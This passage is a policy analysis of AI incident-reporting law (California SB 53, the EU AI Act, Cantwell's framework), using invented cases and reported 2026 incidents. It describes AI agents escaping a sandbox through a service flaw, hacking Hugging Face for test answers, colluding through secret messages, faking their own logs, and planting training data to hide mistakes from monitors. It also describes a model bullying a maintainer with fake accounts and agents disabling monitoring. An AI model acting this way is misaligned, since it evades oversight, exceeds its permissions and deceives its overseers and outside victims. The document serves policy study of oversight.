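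Regular disclosure suits that gradual change better than incident reporting does. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the American advocacy group ARI, would have developers tell the federal government in confidence how far they have automated their own research, every quarter and again after a material change. If a developer reported in March that people reviewed every change to its training code and in June that they reviewed one in ten, officials would learn something important even though nothing had failed.

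SB 53 requires large developers to summarize the risks of using their models internally. These summaries serve a similar purpose, but the developer decides what to assess. LawAI points out that a company can limit what the state learns by assessing the risks less thoroughly.

Neither law names self-improvement as a reportable event. If a model rewrote its successor's training code without permission but recorded every change in a log that nobody read, it would not have deceived its developer, so California would require a report only if death, injury or catastrophic damage followed. The EU definition would cover the incident only if it led to one of four listed harms. Cantwell's framework could therefore cover a type of failure that neither law names, if a bill defined self-improvement in terms of events a developer can recognise.

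### Three invented cases

In the first invented case, a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a frontier model from a developer's servers, and nobody is injured. The model is on sale in Europe. California's weights trigger does not apply without death or injury. The theft does not count as a catastrophic loss under SB 53 either. The law protects intangible property, and the weights could be worth more than $1 billion, but the incident has to involve the model doing one of the listed things, and here the model did nothing. The EU definition by itself probably does not cover the theft, because no physical property was harmed, but the guidelines do, since they give exfiltration of model parameters as an example.

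Cantwell's framework leaves open which failures count as reportable. For example, a developer could argue that the theft of a frontier model need not be reported because the model itself worked perfectly, even though most people would call the theft a serious security failure.

In the second case, a user in France asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together. The chatbot wrongly says that they are, and the user takes both and dies. The developer trained the model with more than 10^26 operations and runs the chatbot itself. One death is far below California's catastrophic threshold, and wrong medical advice is not on the list of conduct. A lawyer could argue that the answer was a loss of control, which requires only one death, but that would stretch the term to cover nearly every error a model makes.

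In the EU, the developer would have to report if the answer was reasonably likely to have led to the death. The user's decision to take the medicines does not rule out a causal link, because the definition includes indirect causes. If the user had taken both before asking, there would be no causal link. Cantwell's phrase might cover the death, but the framework's emphasis on catastrophic risks makes this far from certain.

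The third case takes place entirely inside a company. A developer assigns a model to clean the training data for its successor. The model adds examples that teach the successor to hide mistakes from its monitors, and writes in the log that it only removed duplicates. An engineer finds the change two weeks later, before the successor's release.

California's deception trigger comes close to describing this. The model deceived the developer with a false log entry, which helped it get round the developer's controls, and nobody had set up a test to elicit the deception. The developer would still have to decide whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The successor was trained to hide its mistakes, which seems a good reason to say yes, but the developer could argue that it caught the problem in time. The weights trigger requires death or injury, so the unauthorised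 changes that the altered data produced in the successor's weights would not be enough on their own.

None of the EU's four harms has occurred. The Code would cover this case only if tampering with training data counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. It could, because the model corrupted data it had no authority to change, but the guidelines' examples are quite different, and it is uncertain whether the Act applies to unreleased models. Cantwell's example fits best because, although the model was told to clean the data, nobody told it to change the successor's behaviour, and the change weakened a safety control.

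| Invented case | SB 53 | EU definition alone | EU definition with guidelines and Code | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, no injury | No | Probably not | Yes | Unclear |
| Chatbot linked to one death | No | Yes, if a causal link is reasonably likely | Yes, on the same condition | Unclear |
| Model secretly alters its successor's training | Possibly, as deception | No | Unclear | Probably |

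SB 53 does not clearly require a report in any of the three cases. Fischer and Presta likewise found that no real breakout by an AI agent has clearly met the law's definition of a reportable incident. They add that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition. A federal bill that copied the state laws would therefore miss the one kind of failure Cantwell has named, unless the model also deceived its developer.

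### Terms without agreed measures

A wider definition would face the Institute for Security and Technology's objection to OpenAI's blueprint, that several of the dangers have no agreed measure and that the 2022 cyber-incident law shows how long a definition can stay unsettled. In the institute's commentary, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) presses this objection especially hard for self-improvement, arguing that an obligation to monitor it "cannot bind anyone until the measurement exists".

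The existing definition most open to the objection is "materially increased catastrophic risk", which has been part of California law since January. It is hard to prove that a developer was wrong not to report under this definition, and a developer that wants to comply cannot be sure when it must report.

One reply is that a legislature can put a broad phrase in the law and let an agency define it by rulemaking. In the United States, the agency normally publishes a draft rule, invites comments and gives reasons for the final version. Khan values this process because open consultation makes it harder for regulated companies to capture the agency, and a predictable procedure lets companies plan. The agency could also update the rule as models changed, without waiting for Congress.

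The 2022 law is an awkward precedent for this reply because Congress also left that law's definition to an agency. An agency can make a vague term precise through rulemaking, but companies have no clear duty until it does.

LawAI's amendments for California would shorten that wait. They would add to the statute a list of observable events that developers must report even if nobody was harmed. These include unauthorised access to unreleased weights, damage to critical infrastructure, and a model evading its developer's controls or mounting a cyberattack on its own. Cal OES, the state emergency office that receives the reports, could add categories by regulation. Developers would also have to report near misses and anything else they believed material to public safety, public health or national security.

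The proposal would cover the stolen weights if the model was unreleased, and it would cover the altered training data with no need to argue about catastrophic risk. It would not cover the death from wrong medical advice, because LawAI includes deaths and injuries only under catastrophic categories of conduct. Its wording on circumventing controls, like the phrase about permissions in the senators' letter, has no threshold of seriousness, so it would include a coding agent that finds another route to a blocked website. If Cal OES can add categories, it should probably also be able to exempt trivial cases. The House's FRONTIER Act, which would make escapes reportable, raises a similar question about trivial cases.

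California cannot yet update its definition this way. The annual review that SB 53 requires covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "critical safety incident". Executive Order N-9-26 has since directed a state agency to recommend a new definition that would include loss-of-control incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. The legislature would have to enact it.

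The European Commission can amend its guidelines without changing the Act, which is faster than writing an American rule. LawAI urges the Commission to confirm that offensive actions by a model count as cybersecurity breaches and to specify which near misses also count. But a provider could still dispute the amended guidelines in court, whereas an American rule binds developers once it is in force.

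## Failures without injury and failures during testing: the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. The attack injured nobody, and California officials said OpenAI did not have to report it. Models from Anthropic caused two smaller incidents during tests that year, one by filing visa applications on a live government website and the other by submitting malicious code to a real software project.

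### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, so that it could measure their ability accurately. The agents ran in a sandbox whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get onto the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might store the test answers, and they broke in to look for them.

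The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

Hugging Face had to stop an intrusion and work out what the intruders had accessed. When OpenAI came forward, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data. Fischer and Presta write that most of the year's reported attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data.

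The public first heard of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, which announced the breach on 16 July without saying whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July. The companies' accounts of the detection differ in emphasis. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, its own security team noticed the unusual activity, Hugging Face's team stopped the attack, and the two teams then got in touch. KQED adds that Hugging Face had ended the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI could have seen that something was wrong without knowing where its agents had gone.

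The details came out slowly, starting with a 23-page report from Hugging Face in late July, which Fortune (2026) called an account of the first significant autonomous AI hack. OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on 26 August (Forlini, 2026). The outside groups could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had handled the problem.

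The public might never have learned of the intruders if Hugging Face had not noticed them. Mission Local reports that in September Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. Nobody had disclosed that incident for about four months.

### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Snow was clearly right about most of the act's triggers.

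The trigger for model weights requires a death or injury, and the published accounts of the attack do not describe any theft of weights. The trigger for loss of control also requires a death or injury. The agents plainly exceeded the limits OpenAI set for them, but they did not kill or injure anyone.

The agents' conduct fits the catastrophic-risk trigger well. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the act lists. But the harm to Hugging Face appears to have been far below the act's catastrophic thresholds.

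Deception is a closer call because that trigger requires no harm. An agent that fakes its own activity log deceives whoever relies on it, in this case OpenAI. The act excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, so KQED goes too far in writing that the act expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. OpenAI could reply that hackers cover their tracks, so a test of hacking invites some deception. That reply would be stronger if the agents had altered only the logs of a target inside the test, and not their own activity logs, which exist so that the developer can supervise them.

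The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents secretly coordinating to attack an outside company seem to demonstrate this. But the act provides no baseline for measuring the increase, and OpenAI could argue that agents looking for test answers showed no willingness to cause a catastrophe.

Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports, so Cal OES may not have known about the faked logs. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make AI companies report every computer security breach. That answer is sensible when a criminal breaks into an AI company's computers, but less convincing when the company's own models carry out the attack and falsify the record of what they did. The officials' conclusion is defensible, but it was less certain than Snow made it sound.

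Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53 at all. An office that has received no reports cannot easily tell whether nothing reportable has happened or developers are not reporting incidents.

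Because the state had no report, Attorney General Rob Bonta had to open an investigation and issue subpoenas to get the facts. On 16 November, he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and withheld the full set of incidents it knew about (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what its models did and has dealt constructively with Bonta's office. A wider reporting duty might not have prevented the lawsuit, but it would have given the state an initial account over the summer without a subpoena.

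### Whether OpenAI had to tell the EU

OpenAI notified the AI Office, and it had good reasons to. The Commission's guidelines already treated serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents under Article 55 of the AI Act, and OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice, which contains a similar commitment. The AI Office was also about to gain its enforcement powers, which began on 2 August according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July. A cautious company would have notified the office in these circumstances even if its lawyers thought the law did not require it.

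Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether the law required anyone to report the attack. It may not have caused the kind of harm that the EU AI Act's own definition requires. The attack killed and injured nobody. Hugging Face matters to AI developers but is hardly critical infrastructure, and the definition covers only irreversible disruptions of such infrastructure. LawAI believes "property" means physical objects, in which case the loss of data is not harm to property.

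The most plausible of the four harms is a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, because these rights include the protection of personal data. If the agents had copied the personal data of Hugging Face's European users, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that nothing reportable had happened. In July, OpenAI could not yet rule out that the agents had done so.

The guidelines make a duty to report more likely. They cover serious breaches related to the model's own infrastructure, but it is uncertain whether they also cover a model's attacks on someone else's computers. That uncertainty may not matter here, because the agents breached OpenAI's systems as well as Hugging Face's, moving through OpenAI's research network before they reached the internet. OpenAI could argue that a research network is separate from the infrastructure a model runs on. Still, if the guidelines state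 the law correctly and the Act applied to the test, OpenAI probably had to report.

### The research exemption

Whether the Act applied to the test is a separate dispute. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on AI models before they go on the market or into service. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope. If they are right, OpenAI's notification was voluntary, and the Act would not require a developer to report any escape by a model it had not yet released.

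The lawyers have a strong textual argument, because an evaluation of hacking ability is testing by any ordinary meaning of the word. The exemption also has a rationale, since the Act regulates what companies sell or put into service in the EU, and laws on hacking and data protection still apply to laboratory work.

But the exemption ends when a model goes on the market. KQED describes one of the attacking models as an "even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that Sol was already available. If European customers were using Sol in July, the exemption would not clearly cover further tests of it. OpenAI might then argue that the unreleased model did the damage, and an investigator would have to work out which agents ran on which model.

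Article 2(8) also keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act. The Act uses that phrase for trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, so a court would have to read this exception very broadly to cover agents that reached the internet by accident.

The Commission appears to be preparing a different argument. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and cyber offence. On this argument, the provider would have broken the law by assessing those risks poorly, and the attack would be evidence that it did. This is easiest to argue for a model already on sale. For a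 model still in development, the Commission would have to explain why the duty to assess risks begins before the exemption ends.

The Commission is also looking at Anthropic because a Claude model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed the requests in October without naming the companies. The requests cover security, external evaluation, monitoring of how models are used, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. The hijacking of the German website in May would be one such case if Reuters correctly identified whose agents were responsible.

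On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission had not announced any by 6 December, and a spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Even if the investigations go ahead, they may not settle whether Article 55 required a report. A company can assess its risks badly and still report the resulting incident on time, so the Commission could find a breach in risk assessment without ruling on reporting.

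### Visa applications and malicious code

Anthropic had instructed a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, Hoefer writes, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the episode had never compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

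SB 53 did not require Anthropic to do so, because the applications injured nobody and, in Hoefer's account, the model did not deceive its developer. The EU definition does not cover the applications either, because none of its four harms followed, and submitting a form to a public website is not a cybersecurity breach in any normal sense.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, ran the other test. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and calls the conduct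 "a severe form of dishonesty".

This dishonesty did not make the incident reportable in California, because the model deceived the maintainer and SB 53 counts only deception of the developer. Under the EU rules, the incident was at most a near miss. It could have led to a serious cybersecurity breach if the maintainer had accepted the code and other people had installed it. A report would be due only if near misses count, which LawAI considers unclear. The research exemption could also apply if the model was not yet on the European market.

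SB 53 and Article 55 both require the developer to report, but when an outsider runs the test, the developer may know only what the tester tells it. Google was in a similar position when its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it.

### What Cantwell's wording would cover

Cantwell probably had events like the Hugging Face attack in mind when she called for reports of "serious failures", since she had cited it in the Senate in July. But her framework does not expressly make escapes reportable. Her one example, unsafe recursive self-improvement, does not fit the attack, because agents that steal test answers are not improving themselves or building a successor.

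The malicious code is harder to classify. The model already had internet access, so it did not escape from anything. Most people would still call it a serious failure when a model attacks a stranger's project and invents people to bully the maintainer. Anthropic would be the company reporting it, although it did not run the test or choose to give the model internet access. A bill would need to specify whether a developer is responsible for its model's behaviour in someone else's laboratory.

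It is hard to say whether the visa applications count as a serious failure. The model clearly went beyond its task and acted on a live government system, but the result was 20 useless forms. A bill that borrowed the wording on permissions from the senators' October letter would cover this incident, but a bill that required serious consequences would not.

### The argument for near misses and tests

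GovAI recommended in September extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also called for independent investigation of the serious ones. Its main example of a failure that developers learned concrete lessons from, but that didn't meet California's threshold, is the Hugging Face attack.

The main reason to include near misses is that the harm a failure does often depends on luck. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it had the answers. If they had inferred that the answers were on a hospital's servers, the same sandbox flaw could have led to a patient's injury, and SB 53 would then have required a report. A threshold based on injury therefore selects incidents partly by chance, which gives other developers little guidance on which mistakes to fix.

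Hoefer argues that collected reports of near misses could also show which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures, and which kinds of alarming behaviour rarely lead to harm. Such reports could therefore reassure officials as well as worry them. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, but no public authority had a full set of reports from which to judge whether the causes were the same.

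The reason to include testing is that new kinds of failure are likely to appear there first, since developers test their most capable models before selling them, sometimes with the safeguards off. OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, and the attack on Hugging Face became public in July. If a law had required a report in May, an official could have asked whether the sandbox was secure, although OpenAI might have given the wrong answer.

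Internal use raises a similar concern. According to Boone's account of Bonta's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents it had deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A regulator that hears only about incidents among customers would learn of such a problem after release, if at all.

California and the EU would need different amendments to follow GovAI's advice. SB 53 does not exclude internal incidents, since the section that Counsel Stack reproduces requires each report to state whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. California's main gap is that most of its triggers require injury, so it would gain most from adding near misses. The EU could add near misses through its guidelines, but that would do little for unreleased models if the research exemption covers all testing before release. Covering those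 models might require amending the Act.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

A duty to report failures in tests could make companies test less. Harsh tests are meant to make a model misbehave while nobody can get hurt, so a developer that must report every instance of misbehavior has a reason to choose gentler ones. SB 53 avoids this problem by excluding evaluations designed to elicit deception. A wider law could do the same by exempting any behavior a test was meant to provoke, as long as the effects stayed inside the test. Under that exemption, OpenAI would not have had to report that its models hacked practice targets, but it would have had to report as soon as the models reached the internet.

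### The number of reports

If developers had to report each of the tens of thousands of incidents in the senators' letter, officials could miss an important one. Developers would also have to pay engineers to write reports that nobody would read.

The reporting load would depend on what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face attack involved more than 17,000 actions by 700 agents, but it was a single attack with one cause, so one report could cover it. The 20 visa applications also had one cause. If the senators' figure counts individual agents or test runs, the number of separate failures could be far smaller. A bill should therefore let developers group episodes that share a cause, with some check against hiding a serious case among harmless ones.

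The reports can also be short. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Most of the work is finding out what happened, which a responsible developer would do anyway.

A narrower definition of a near miss would reduce the number further. The voluntary federal guidance from October that Hoefer describes limits the term to events that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an actual incident. That would exclude an agent that tried once to get past an access restriction and gave up, though developers would disagree about many less clear-cut cases. There is little research to guide the choice of definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that existing proposals make conflicting design choices, and that nobody had comprehensively analysed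 when each choice is appropriate.

### Faulty test environments

In the Lawfare article *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) instead blames the faulty test environments the companies built. Thallam argues that the models did not outsmart the companies, and that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures. Thallam is also wary of the drama around frontier models, and mentions a rumour on Capitol Hill that Anthropic's warnings about its own model were marketing.

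State officials hostile to OpenAI have said much the same about the environment. In an August letter from several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. In his lawsuit, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The visa applications fit this explanation too, since they began when a practice form failed to load and the model could reach the real website.

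If Thallam is right, existing security standards would deal with the problem, which weakens some of the case for special AI rules. It does not much weaken the case for reporting, because other companies could check their own systems for a badly built sandbox once they knew about the fault. Aircraft operators similarly have to report mechanical faults as well as pilots' errors. Thallam accepts that Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting regime.

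The diagnosis is also incomplete, because a hole in a sandbox explains how the agents got out but not why they attacked another company to get test answers or why they falsified their logs. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its own scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Better isolation would have protected the maintainer in that test, but it would not have changed what the model was willing to do. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also more often said they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave outside a test.

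A useful report would therefore need to describe both the environment and the model's behaviour. A developer that reported only the flaw in its software service would help others fix their sandboxes. But a customer who later gave the same model legitimate internet access would still not know that it might attack strangers to finish a task.

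## Who receives reports, how soon, and who may read them

In California, a frontier developer reports a critical safety incident to Cal OES, the governor's emergency office, normally within 15 days. In the EU, it reports a serious incident to the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days if it has signed the Code of Practice. A California report can be a few sentences long, while the Code requires an account of the cause and regular updates. The public cannot obtain the reports in California and is unlikely to see many in the EU. Cantwell's framework leaves it to a bill to specify who receives reports, how soon they are due and who may read them.

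### Reports to Cal OES

Developers file through a secure portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use.

The developer does not have to explain the cause or say what it has done to prevent a repeat. If the Hugging Face attack had been reportable, OpenAI could have described it in a paragraph without mentioning the software flaw that let its agents escape their sandbox. Other developers could not have used that report to fix their own sandboxes.

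The 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. Since most of SB 53's triggers require harm, that day can come long after the failure. If a thief copies a model's weights in January and the developer learns on 1 August that someone has used the copy to injure a person, the report is due on 16 August. Constantin reports that OpenAI has asked California to address part of this problem by having SB 53 require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation.

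If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be a police force or a public safety agency and need not be Cal OES. If a model were interfering with equipment in a Fresno hospital, a call to the Fresno police might be enough. SB 53 does not require the police to pass the message on, so Cal OES might first hear of the emergency two weeks later. A lawyer could argue that the call replaces the ordinary report, because the 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour one, but a cautious developer would make both the call and the report.

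The 24-hour rule applies only while someone is in imminent danger. If a model has caused a death but the developer has already switched it off, the developer has 15 days to report. In November, California's Government Operations Agency, after consulting Cal OES, recommended expanding incident reporting and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The 15-day deadline may be too slow for that power, because a shutdown order would achieve little if officials learned of the emergency two weeks later.

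Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but they don't have to. Cal OES must review every report from a developer but has no deadline for doing so. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Michael Chen, who contributed to the paper, has since joined Cal OES, so the office has at least one person who knows the subject.

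Members of the public can use the same portal, though Cal OES doesn't have to review their reports. Public reports could matter when the victim notices an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. But an outsider would struggle to explain why an incident qualifies, because several triggers depend on facts inside the company, such as whether a model deceived its developer. People who work on safety at a frontier developer are more likely to know these facts, and SB 53 forbids the company to punish them for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

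Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of internal-use risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule and tell Cal OES in writing. If a company found in January that its coding agents could switch off their monitors, the state might read about it in April, even if no one had been hurt. Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries.

### Reports to the AI Office

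Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Reports go to the AI Office and sometimes also to national authorities. They must include relevant information about the incident and, unlike California's reports, possible corrective measures.

The Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into fixed limits for the companies that sign it. The time runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the limit depends on the harm:

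- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of a model's weights
- **10 days** for a death
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations

Companies have more time to report a death than a power cut, probably because a grid failure can spread while officials wait, whereas a report cannot undo a death. Reasonable suspicion is enough to start the two-day limit, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out, so a company cannot wait for proof that its model caused the disruption.

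The initial report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It also covers the company's response and its recommendations to the authorities. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. Companies must keep the reports for at least five years, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes.

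The later reports add a root-cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed, and any patterns from the company's monitoring that may be connected to the incident. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says these patterns can include data on near misses. The AI Office can therefore learn of near misses that were not reportable by themselves, but only after a serious incident. Act legal also explains that a company missing some of the facts at first must report what it knows and record which facts are missing.

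OpenAI's conduct in Australia shows the value of an incomplete early report. One of its agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The Code's staged reports would have removed the excuse for waiting, and a named recipient with a working portal would have given OpenAI a proper place to send the report.

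### High-risk systems and national authorities

Reports on high-risk systems under Article 73 go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, which checks that products on sale there are safe and lawful. If the place is unknown, the Commission's draft guidance uses the deployer's business location, according to the law firm Freshfields. (A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, such as an employer with recruitment software.)

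The deadlines resemble the Code's. The European Commission's *Article 73* page, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, gives an ordinary limit of 15 days and a limit of 10 days for a death. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. These are outer limits, and the provider must report immediately once a causal link is reasonably likely. It may send an incomplete report first.

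Some providers already report accidents under other laws. A company whose AI medical device injures a patient reports the injury under the EU's medical device rules. Article 73 of the AI Act requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights.

The AI Office, rather than national authorities, will receive incident reports on the high-risk systems it supervises. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the July amendments gave the office exclusive supervision of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold recruitment software that ran on its own model, it would report to the AI Office, whereas a German firm selling similar software based on OpenAI's model would report a failure in Munich to a German authority. This is sensible for failures that begin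 in the model, since one office would see all of them for that company. It would work less well if the German firm's software failed for the same reason and the German authority did not recognise the connection. National authorities must therefore notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident.

### Who may read the reports

SB 53's public-records exemption covers incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks and reports from employees. The statute permits Cal OES and the Attorney General to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but does not require them to, although CalMatters (2025) reported that incident reports would go to the legislature and the governor, possibly with redactions of what companies call trade secrets. Before sharing a report, Cal OES or the Attorney General must "strongly consider" any risks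 to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the public with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, according to the section Counsel Stack reproduces. The report may be hard to write well, because few companies train models with more than 10^26 operations and an incident serious enough to report has probably been in the news. A sentence about agents attacking a model-hosting company would immediately identify OpenAI, but other developers would learn nothing from a report that gave only the number of incidents.

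The EU has no equivalent summary for reports under Article 55. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain, and Article 55 applies this protection to what providers submit. But under the EU's general rules on access to documents, anyone living in the Union can ask the Commission for a report. The Commission can refuse if releasing it would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Most requests would probably fail or produce heavily redacted pages, but the applicant could challenge a refusal in court by arguing that the public interest outweighs the harm.

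California has not yet published a count of incident reports, and the European Commission appears not to have either. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's list of reports that agencies owe the legislature, shows the first summary as due on 1 January 2027 and none filed. The text of OpenAI's notice about the Hugging Face attack is not public, so outsiders cannot check why the office found the company's disclosure insufficient.

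Under the EU AI Act, a company that builds its product on another firm's general-purpose model can complain to the European Commission that the model's provider has broken its obligations, which the Commission says include incident reporting. A company attacked by a model could not use this channel unless it had also built something on that model. California's portal is open to any victim, though victims have no right to a reply.

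Secrecy is useful because an early report may describe a flaw that the developer has not fixed, and publishing it would help criminals. Companies may also write more candidly if competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers cannot read their reports. Both reasons weaken with time. For example, a flaw is no longer dangerous to describe once everyone has repaired it. But neither California nor the EU sets a date after which a full report becomes public.

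### A timeline from 1 March

Suppose a model already on sale in Europe escapes its developer's control on 1 March and interferes with machinery in a French warehouse, causing a truck to seriously injure one worker. The developer trained the model with more than 10^26 operations and has signed the Code of Practice. It learns the same day that its model was responsible.

Both laws require a report of the incident. In California it counts as a loss of control that caused bodily injury, and SB 53 does not explicitly require the injury to happen in the state. In the EU it counts as serious harm to a person's health. The dates below assume that the developer takes the full time allowed, files its initial EU report on 16 March and resolves the incident on 20 April.

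| Date | SB 53 | Article 55 with the Code | Left open for a bill based on Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The time limit starts on discovery | The time limit starts on awareness of the model's involvement | Whether time runs from the event or its discovery |
| 2 March | Notice to a suitable authority, if people are still in imminent danger | No fixed deadline | Whether there is an emergency deadline, and whom to call |
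| 6 March | Nothing due | Initial report, if there was also a serious cybersecurity breach | Whether some failures need faster reports |
| 11 March | Nothing due | Initial report, if the worker died on 1 March | Whether a death shortens the deadline |
| 16 March | Report to Cal OES | Initial report to the AI Office | The ordinary deadline, the recipient and the contents |
| 13 April | Nothing due | Update, because the incident is unresolved | Whether developers must send updates |
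| 19 June | Nothing due | Final report | Whether a final report is due, and who may read it |

If the model had copied its own weights to an outside server on its way to the warehouse, the EU report would be due ten days before California's. If the model were still moving trucks on the evening of 1 March, California's notice would be due first, because the Code's shortest deadline is two days. A bill with the 72-hour deadline from New York's RAISE Act would require the report by 4 March.

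Late discovery pushes back the reporting deadlines. If the developer learned only on 20 March that its model was involved, its reports to Cal OES and the AI Office would both be due on 4 April, five weeks after the injury. The warehouse operator would have known about the accident from the start, but might have mistaken the failure for an ordinary software fault.

Article 73 would also apply if the model were part of a high-risk system and the postponed rules had taken effect. The system's provider would then report by 16 March to the French market surveillance authority, or to the AI Office if it had also developed the model.

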